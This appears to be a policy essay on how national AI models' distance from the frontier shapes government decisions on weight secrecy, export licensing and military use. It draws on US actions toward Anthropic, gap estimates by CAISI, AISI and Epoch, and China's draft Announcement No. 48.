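# How governments' decisions on AI model secrecy, exports and security use change as national models near the frontier

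## Frontier models, national gaps and the three decisions

Government control of artificial intelligence models is a new area of policy. It covers large models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and especially their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers. Since 2023, China, the United States and countries that trail both in AI have had to decide who may hold these weights, which foreigners may use the models, and what their own armed forces and intelligence services may do with them. According to one account, a government lets its models circulate while they trail the best in the world and holds them back as they catch up. Other accounts attribute these choices to domestic politics, a sudden security scare or the commercial interests of developers.

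The frontier is the capability of the world's best AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer keeps the training data and code private. The open frontier is the capability of the best open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only as a service, if at all. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* named Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, as the leading publicly available model in late November 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, as the leading open-weight one. A country's national gap is the number of months by which its best model trails the world's best, on a stated measure.

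### How a model reaches a foreign user

A developer transfers a model most completely by letting others download its weights. Once the weights are on a public site such as Hugging Face, anyone with enough graphics processors can copy them and run the model. The US government has done this with Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, tested GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff sent no queries to Z.ai's service.

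When a user sends a request to a model through an application programming interface (API), the model's weights stay in the developer's data centre and only the answer is sent back. Some capability can still leak through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one. A developer may also place a closed model's weights on servers in another country to serve customers there. No customer receives a copy, but the weights are then under foreign jurisdiction and depend on the security of a foreign site. A foreign buyer can also purchase the whole company, and with it the weights, the code and the staff who could train a successor.

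Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do so. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes releasing the weights as a permanent loss of these options. Copies spread to private machines that no one monitors, and a court order to delete the developer's original files would not affect them. People with copies can also often undo, with little effort, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

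A government that objects to open release therefore has to act before the weights are uploaded, and it may have little time. Moonshot AI began selling access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, eleven days later. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later published them under its own licence.

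### Secrecy, export and sovereign use

A decision on secrecy settles who may know of a model or hold it. A decision on export settles which foreigners may receive or use it. Sovereign use means use by a state's armed forces, intelligence services or other security bodies on terms that the state sets. The United States supplied an example of each within a few months of 2026, all of them in an account in the National Law Review:

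- Secrecy: in July, after a dispute with the government over access, only approved American institutions could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.
- Export: on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5.
- Sovereign use: on 27 February a presidential directive told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though a district court blocked parts of the government's action a month later.

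An export licence is the government permission required to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign recipient. Published rules normally specify which items need one, but the Commerce Department can also impose the requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. It did so in April 2025 for Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China, and the only public record, according to the National Law Review, was Nvidia's filing to investors. Officials weighing such controls have long had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get an equivalent abroad. For AI, open models near the frontier largely settle that question, since requiring a licence for an American service withholds little if a comparable model is free to download.

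Government-ordered secrecy is easy to confuse with a company's commercial decision to keep its model closed. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their weights and Moonshot publishes its own, all as business practices. These practices are evidence of what a government wants only once an official orders, forbids or visibly pressures something.

### Measuring a national gap

To measure a lag in months, an evaluator gives many models the same tests, combines each model's results into one score, and finds when the leading side first had a model as good as the follower's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a GitHub project that compares open and proprietary models, uses a simple version of this method. An open model released on date D has a gap of D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Intelligence Index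 of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but the formula does not include this nine-point difference.

CAISI calculates its score using item response theory, a technique from scoring school exams, with models in place of students. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. CAISI chooses the values that best fit the observed results, giving each broad subject equal weight, and scales the scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of success.

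On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. CAISI fitted capability scores to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at "about 8 months", the time since the release of GPT-5, its nearest American equivalent. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

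Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, deliberately or not, but cannot easily do so for tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that people who run private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided that problem by running the weights itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on a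 standard science test.

There are still reasons to be suspicious of CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which says the evaluations of Chinese models respond to a directive in President Trump's AI Action Plan. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the centre likely had a political agenda, and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. But CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and its next major assessment implied a smaller gap. That assessment, completed on 8 July using nearly the same method and 15 benchmarks, found that GLM-5.2 matched the overall capability of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI gave no lag in months, but GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so the release dates imply a lag of about six months. CAISI's eight-month figure seems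 more trustworthy than DeepSeek's two-month figure, at least for tasks that resemble CAISI's tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares open models with closed ones regardless of country. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index and found the latest date when the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores contain error, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this generous rule, and six months on the same data if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

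Epoch's number can be used as an estimate of the Chinese national gap in that period because the best open model in its table, Kimi K2.6, also scored above every other Chinese model listed. It would not be a good estimate for a country whose best model is closed. Epoch adds that leading closed developers do not always release their strongest systems. Outsiders cannot test those systems, so the true gap may be longer than any published figure, including those given here.

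AISI measures only hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. It also had models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore published a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare before a capability that companies now guard becomes available to anyone. The lag also roughly limits how long an export control could keep the capability from foreigners.

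### The gap in 2026

The average lag Epoch measured for open models had grown from three months to four, but CAISI's and AISI's figures showed the gap already shrinking when Kimi K3 appeared in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page, in tests by the evaluator Arena. It ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* took up his argument and put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

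Hacking tests gave a much less impressive result. British and American government evaluators published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks that asked for a working attack on browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. The evaluators did not estimate the gap in months. An official in Beijing or Washington could have defended any estimate from two weeks to six months that week.

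The gap narrows most in a Bloomberg Intelligence series that compares Chinese and US models' scores on the public benchmark LiveBench. Chinese models trailed by 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) puts the gap at 6% in June. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, published after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, puts it at 3% by early October. That model scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. These percentages don't convert into months of lag, however, and V4 Pro's results in May show that one model can come close to another on familiar problems while remaining far behind on new ones.

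Other evidence from the autumn pointed to a longer lag. Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth place by mid-September as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months, dated 23 September, on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. It also lists a lag of 6 to 7 months, dated 16 October, in hacking ability for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of scarcer chips and stronger defences against distillation.

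The nine-month figure is a projection, and the article gives no method for it. The article starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, of three to six months for open models, and it treats Epoch's result on hacking as if it covered capability in general. The gap was still probably wider in November than in July, given how many American models had overtaken Kimi K3. No evaluator has shown this widening with the same test across the whole period, so its size is uncertain.

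Index scores cannot supply that missing information, because neither the scores nor the gaps between them are comparable across different versions of an index. In November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference of 18 points. In June, Fable 5 had led GLM-5.2 by nine. But Artificial Analysis had changed its methodology in between, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. Compared directly, the June and November figures would mean that the best Chinese model's score had fallen from at least 51 to 47 in five months, even though Moonshot's models had moved ahead of GLM-5.2 in that time.

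## Why distance from the frontier might change a government's decisions

A country whose models trail the world's best gives away little by publishing them, because its strongest rivals already have better ones. It can also gain users, outside developers who build on its models, and some influence over how other countries adopt AI. A country at or near the frontier has more to lose, because publishing its weights could make a rival more capable and would end any period in which its armed forces had a model nobody else could match. If governments reason this way, they should tolerate or encourage release while their country is far behind and restrict it as the country catches up.

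There is some evidence that releasing models openly wins users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes American firms moving work to Chinese open models, which match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices. It also cautions that efficient engineering, commercial strategy and public support could each explain a low price, and that the available information is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The gain in users therefore doesn't show what Beijing intended.

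### What the claim predicts

For the cases from 2023 to 2026, a near follower is a country less than a year behind the frontier, and a distant follower is one further behind. China was a near follower by every 2026 estimate given above. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, but setting it before looking at the cases makes it harder to adjust the cutoff to fit them.

| Decision | Distant follower | Near follower | Leader |
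|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Developers publish their best weights freely | Officials begin to review or delay the strongest releases | The weights of the best models stay secret, and sometimes the models' existence does too |
| Export | The state promotes its models abroad | Older models go abroad, while the newest need permission | Rivals get no weights, though allies may buy access |
| Sovereign use | Armed forces use foreign or open models where they can | Armed forces move to domestic models | Armed forces get early or exclusive use of domestic models |

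The predictions on secrecy and export follow directly from what each country would lose. Those on sovereign use also depend on what a defence ministry wants, which is the best model available and a supplier that no foreign government can order to stop supplying it. A distant follower cannot have both, since the best models are foreign. A near follower can have a domestic supplier if it accepts a slightly worse model, and a leader can have both.

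It would count against the claim if a distant follower kept its weights secret, a leader published its best model, or a country closed most of its gap without changing its policies. If the claim is right, restrictions should come after the gap narrows and loosen if the country falls behind again.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows when closing a model would pay. It compares closing with open release:

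Value of closing = (v − r) × min(L, S) + h × min(M, S) − K

Here v is the monthly value of exclusive use, and r is the monthly income lost by keeping the model closed. L is the number of months until rivals match the model, and S is the number until it leaks. h is the monthly harm avoided by keeping the model from third parties, such as criminals, and M is the number of months until an equal open model appears. K is the lasting loss of users who settle on another country's models. The numbers below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units.

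Suppose v − r = 3, K = 10 and h = 0, and the model does not leak early. With a two-month lead, closing the model is worth 3 × 2 − 10 = −4, so release is better. With a six-month lead, closing is worth 3 × 6 − 10 = 8. The break-even lead is 10/3, or about 3.3 months. If a model with a six-month lead leaks after two months, the value of closing it drops to −4, because exclusive use ends with the leak but the lost users do not return. A government that cannot protect the weights therefore has much less reason to close the model.

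For a follower, L = 0, because the leader already has an equal model and exclusive use is worth nothing. But if no equal open model will appear for six months, and keeping this one from criminals avoids harm worth 2 a month, closing it is worth 2 × 6 − 10 = +2. The follower may therefore close its model while still behind. M depends on when the next-best developer willing to publish matches the follower's model, regardless of how far ahead the closed models are. If that developer were four months away, closing would be worth 2 × 4 − 10 = −2, and the follower should release its model.

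Distance from the frontier affects the formula only indirectly, through L, the lead over rivals, and loosely through M. A country could be equally far from the frontier in two different years and rightly choose differently, because another developer had started releasing open models or because its laboratories had become easier to steal from.

K could also change the answer. With K = 4, even a two-month lead would make closing worth +2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* infers that switching costs are substantial, since many users keep paying several times the price of an open model. Switching costs affect K in both directions, because users who have already built on a country's models will be slow to leave when it closes the next one, but newcomers who choose a competitor will be hard to win back.

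The formula leaves out a lot. It treats the monthly values as constant and K as fixed no matter how long a model stays closed. It also assumes that officials know L. In July 2026, defensible estimates of the American lead over China ranged from two weeks to six months. In this example, those estimates give results from −8.5 to +8, so two officials who agreed on every other value could have recommended opposite policies.

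### Openness as a temporary policy

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a project could start open and close later. He thought this might work. If the most dangerous stage of AI is still far off, anything published today will have spread anyway by the time that stage arrives, so early openness has little downside. But a reversible policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI, and the hope of such sharing was one of the main reasons to favour openness.

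A government that encourages release to win foreign users faces the same difficulty. Those users have less reason to depend on the country's models if they expect it to close them once it catches up. Publishing the weights reduces the problem, since users keep the version they have downloaded, but they have no assurance of getting its successor. A follower that obviously plans to close its models later should therefore gain less influence from release than the simple claim suggests.

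Bostrom also noted that when everyone has the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data determine who is ahead. A leader with most of the world's chips could publish its methods and keep much of its lead. Releasing weights gives away more, because the recipient gets the result of the training without paying for it and needs only enough hardware to run the model. Running a model can still take a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for Kimi K3.

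Bostrom asked which kinds of openness would be good for the world. He set aside the tactical advantages to particular developers and did not predict what governments would do. His paper supports the mechanism behind the claim, that the disadvantages of openness grow as the decisive stage approaches, but it gives no evidence that officials notice this or act on it.

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, come closer to a theory of state decisions. They ask when an asset needs attention from the highest levels of government, and give a rough formula:

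Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality means benefits or risks to the country that firms and individual military organisations will not take into account. Nationalization here means the degree to which those effects are a matter of rivalry between nations, not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because its benefits spread easily to rivals. Since the factors multiply, a very low score on any of them makes the product low.

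Under the formula, a closed AI model with no foreign equal scores high on nationalization, while an open-weight model scores low because every country can have it. A government partly determines the score by deciding whether to release its model, but another country's release can also lower it. Because of this problem of foreign availability, a leading country may lose its reason for secrecy while keeping its lead in general capability.

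Ding and Dafoe distinguish several ways for an asset to be strategic, and these suggest different policies for a country that leads in AI. Aircraft engines are strategic because they are so hard to start making that a lead lasts for decades, which is an argument for guarding a lead in AI if it is also durable. Railways in the nineteenth century were strategic because they raised productivity across the economy, which is an argument for spreading an AI model widely at home. Nitrates became strategic for Germany in the First World War when the British blockade cut off supplies from Chile. A distant follower that relies on foreign models is similarly vulnerable, so it worries about losing access to them rather than about giving away its own technology.

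The theory concerns what governments should treat as strategic. Ding and Dafoe argue that American officials consistently misjudged this during the rivalry with Japan in the late 1980s. If they are right, the theory could describe the national interest correctly and still predict policy badly. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarised their paper as showing that AI is less strategic than people may think, but that judgement predates the models discussed here.

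### Showing a capability and controlling access to it

The worked example omits a political drawback of secrecy, which is that a rival won't be impressed by a capability it doesn't know about. Revealing the capability, however, may help the rival find a way to counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of secret military capabilities in long peacetime rivalries, Green and Long conclude that states reveal a capability more readily if it could be replicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

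A state can reveal some things about an AI model and conceal others. A leading state can publish test scores, or let its companies do so, while keeping the weights in a guarded data centre. Rivals then learn roughly how capable the model is but can't run it. But if an intelligence service uses the model to find a flaw in widely used software, revealing the flaw lets the other side repair it. On Green and Long's reasoning, a government near the frontier should therefore advertise its model's general capability and hide specific operations. Public boasting about a national model is thus poor evidence that the government has given up on secrecy.

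Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a leading state can benefit from foreigners' use of its systems. Global networks tend to converge on a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment messages. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging. In internet communications, the United States could watch traffic but lacked the institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

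This changes the prediction for export policy, because a leader that wants influence should sell API access widely, withhold the weights and keep the threat of a cutoff in reserve. API access keeps foreign users dependent on servers in the leader's territory, where the government may be able to see requests or stop the service. Publishing the weights or refusing all foreign customers would give up both powers. A ban on all foreign use would therefore be hard for this theory to explain, unless officials thought the immediate danger outweighed the lost influence.

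In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply the idea to the American order of June 2026, which they call a chokepoint being closed. They expect such orders to lose their power with use: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China all paid for their own systems.

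Farrell and Newman's argument fits AI imperfectly. They exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and an open-weight model on a user's own servers nearly fits that description. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with the banks that stay, whereas a company can change its AI model without waiting for others to do the same. The prices people pay for closed models suggest that switching still has drawbacks. Access to the best closed models is probably a real chokepoint for as long as they are clearly better than the alternatives, though a weaker one than SWIFT.

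A distant follower can hardly hope to match the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power. *Sovereign AI* (2025), written with developing economies such as India in mind, treats some dependencies as inevitable and acceptable, and the planner's task as controlling the others, including those in computing infrastructure and models. A distant follower's policy on sovereign use may therefore depend more on which supplier it trusts than on how far it is from the frontier.

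### Four other explanations

Governments might respond to how dangerous a model is, regardless of who else has a similar one. If so, any government would have reason to control a model that can break into well-defended networks, however far the model is from the frontier. The strongest models are usually also the most dangerous, so for the leading country this explanation predicts nearly the same decisions as the claim that distance from the frontier matters.

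Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a formal model that includes both considerations. Capable adversaries, such as foreign states, acquire a substitute for a withheld model at a yearly rate λ, so that their expected wait is 1/λ years. In the simplest version, the advantage of release over control is

Ψ(λ) = Ψ(0) + (a/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

where a is the yearly harm these adversaries do once they have the capability and ρ is the discount rate. The faster they find substitutes, the less control prevents and the better release looks. Control is preferable below some threshold of λ and release above it, which resembles the role of L in the worked example. But the threshold may not exist. If casual misuse is severe enough, control remains better even when hostile states get a substitute at once, because it still keeps the model from people who could not have obtained one otherwise.

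Commey then ran a more detailed version of the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of cases when adversary substitution was in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it was in the fastest. Its share rose from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for casual misuse, so the result depended more on danger than on rivals' speed. However, the ranges are assumptions, and widening them raised the overall share for controlled access from 7.7% to 32.3%. The model also ranks policies by their benefit to society and puts no value on one nation's advantage over another. It shows that the danger explanation is coherent, but provides little evidence of how much weight real officials give it.

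The best test of whether danger or distance from the frontier drives policy is a country that falls behind while its models keep getting more capable, as China may have been doing in the autumn of 2026. Its controls should still tighten if danger drives policy, but loosen or at least stop tightening if distance does. Controls based on danger should also apply to risky users at home and single out abilities such as hacking, while controls based on national advantage should fall mainly on foreigners and cover commercially valuable abilities too. Perceived danger matters more than measured danger. For example, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 to publish the weights of its largest version, although the model was weak by the standards of 2026.

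A government might also imitate a rival. Officials may use a foreign rule as a template, want a matching tool for negotiations, or fear looking careless. Imitation would be more likely if a new control appeared soon after the rival's, in similar legal terms, with no recent change in the country's distance from the frontier. Timing alone is weak evidence, since the same hacking incident could prompt both governments to act. Drafts that predate the rival's move would be strong evidence against imitation. If a country far behind the frontier adopted a leader's controls, that would suggest imitation, because its distance from the frontier would not explain the decision.

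Governments may instead mainly want to keep firms and talent at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. They argue that controls become less effective as experts take their knowledge to other countries. A government worried about this would restrict foreign takeovers, relocation and perhaps travel by researchers. It might well still allow open release of model weights, since, as Bostrom observed, the most able researchers prefer employers who let them publish. If a government allowed free downloads but strictly limited researchers' movement and company sales, that would therefore suggest its motive was to keep talent. Strict limits on all three would fit either explanation, because a team that leaves can train a successor to a secret model.

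Finally, the companies may be deciding for commercial reasons. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue, user dependence and usage data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Open release can undercut a competitor's product, attract developers and establish a standard. These incentives give a trailing company a reason to publish and a leading one a reason to charge. In the worked example, r is negative for a company that earns more by closing its model, which makes closing attractive even if exclusive use has no military value. Without any government involvement, these choices could produce the whole pattern of secrecy that the claim predicts, so this is probably the hardest alternative to rule out.

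Companies' stated reasons do not establish whether a decision to publish or withhold a model was commercial. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes Meta's support for open weights as ideological, and notes that OpenAI cited safety concerns when it delayed an open-weight release. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some warnings about dangerous models are partly publicity to help companies compete for investment. Comparing companies under the same government is more useful. If one closes its models while its competitors keep publishing theirs, the cause is probably commercial, unless officials stopped a release that the company had already announced.

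## China: from open release to draft export controls, 2023–2026

Chinese companies published the weights of many of their best models between 2023 and 2026, and by the summer of 2026 those models were within months of the frontier. In October 2026 the government proposed requiring a licence to send the most advanced models' weights abroad. This order of events is roughly what one would expect if distance from the frontier drives policy, but the draft would be poorly suited to closing China's models, because it offers automatic licences for open release and does not restrict API access.

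### Why Chinese developers published their weights

The companies had good commercial reasons to publish. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes them as fast followers that gave up revenue for trust, worldwide adoption and a recognised brand. A foreign firm may hesitate to send its data to a server in Beijing, but it can run downloaded weights on its own machines and examine how the model is built.

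Low prices helped Chinese models gain users. In July 2026, *미국에 이어 중국도 AI 모델 제한 검토?*, an article in the South Korean daily 경향신문, reported that Chinese models held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a tenth as much as advanced American models. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most companies do, so the ranking may well exaggerate China's share of the whole market.

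A shortage of chips probably also encouraged Chinese companies to release their models openly. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and a company with too few chips struggles to serve customers worldwide from its own data centres. Once it publishes the weights, other firms can run the model on their hardware. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

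The companies withheld their training data, the software that prepares it and their training code, as ChinaTalk points out. A competitor that downloads Kimi K3 can run it and study its design but cannot easily repeat the work that produced it.

These motives are enough to explain the releases without any order from Beijing. The state regulated its AI companies heavily at home, with strict content controls and licensing, but it did not use its main legal instrument for keeping technology in the country.

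### The export catalogue before 2026

That instrument is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue jointly. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, dates the first catalogue to 2001 and lists revisions in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025.

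The 2020 revision came during a dispute over TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban the app unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American assets to an American company. Beijing then added algorithms to the catalogue, according to The Straits Times, which gave it a say in the sale. Officials were reacting to a foreign demand, which explains the change without any sudden advance in Chinese technology. But TikTok was already successful worldwide, so the case also fits a government that protects technologies in which its companies excel.

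DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The release showed how close an open Chinese model could come to the leading American ones. Six months later the two ministries revised the catalogue again but still did not include large language models. They added an entry on preparing battery cathode materials, amended one on metals, and removed three on traditional architecture and building environments. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the revised catalogue as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The translation's introductory note describes the battery entries as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in that field.

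ChinaTalk sees a similar pattern in recent additions, which mostly concern rare earths, magnets and battery materials. China dominates world production of these, and controlling the know-how gives it leverage over other countries. In mid-2025, Beijing restricted technologies in which it led, but not language models, where it trailed. This omission is only weak evidence for the claim about distance from the frontier, because officials may not yet have worked out how to treat a model as an export.

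### The Manus sale and the July 2026 talks

Beijing blocked the sale of an AI company before it proposed any limit on model weights. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had begun in China and moved to Singapore. Manus makes AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then led a security review that ended in the deal's reversal.

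Foreigners could meanwhile download the weights of most leading Chinese models for free. Because the Chinese government allowed this but stopped Meta from taking over Manus, it seems to care more about losing companies and engineers than about losing finished models. Manus is an imperfect test, because it built agents rather than frontier models. Still, the government is unlikely to be more willing to allow a foreign takeover of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

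The first reports of possible limits on the models themselves came in the summer of 2026. On 7 July, citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to AI models. The limits might begin with the next generation of models, according to an account of the Reuters story in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The government issued no such order that month.

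The talks became public 25 days after the American order to Anthropic. 경향신문 wrote that the order had strengthened a view in China that AI models, like semiconductors, are core national assets that need to be controlled. It also suggested that the rapid improvement of Chinese models had given officials a justification. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just scored one point above Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Artificial Analysis index. Imitation of the United States and the narrowing gap would each explain the talks, but the two possible causes arrived within weeks of each other, so the timing doesn't show which one led to them.

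Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 suggests that Beijing had not already decided to close China's best models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model yet, nine days after the Reuters report. It promised at the launch to publish the weights, and later did. Officials therefore had advance notice of the most important release of the year, and it still went ahead. The report did not name Moonshot, but the ministries were very likely aware of the company.

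Some observers expected a compromise in which Chinese companies would keep publishing ordinary models but withhold the most advanced. Lim Kyung-tae, a professor at KAIST in South Korea, told the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun that these companies were already tending to close their most advanced models and would do so more in future. If he is right, companies will close some models for their own commercial reasons, and outsiders could easily mistake those closures for the result of a state order.

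### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. According to *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通, the list contains 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries proposed to prohibit the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, and they took public comments until 15 November.

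In AI, the draft would prohibit six technologies and restrict 17, by the count in Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. The American law firm Akin gives a fuller list in English. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited group covers:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
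- large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law;
- high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence and critical infrastructure;
- certain systems for checking whether media are authentic, with at least 95% accuracy and recall, that deal with risks from sending Chinese network data across borders.

The restricted group is more varied. It includes AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, several agent technologies, some designs for AI and memory chips, and methods for linking clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerators. It also includes voiceprint recognition and translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages, which have little to do with the frontier. The most relevant entries here cover large models trained on "important data" and the core technology of models that are especially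 large or capable.

*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reprints in full the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers about the draft. The ministry called the revision routine and denied it was aimed at any country. It said other major economies already controlled exports in these three fields and that China had looked to international practice. On AI, it warned that hacking tools could reach non-state groups or malicious organisations and threaten China and the rest of the world. It also said it wanted to encourage open source, international cooperation and sharing.

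The ministry added that it had consulted research bodies, industry associations and major companies before drafting. This makes the July report of talks more believable, although the ministry did not name the companies or say when the consultations took place.

### Which models would need a licence

The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

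- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- its capability is at a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology covers the finished weights and also, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for training the model better or running it faster. A company could therefore need a licence to sell a training method to a foreign laboratory, even without handing over a model.

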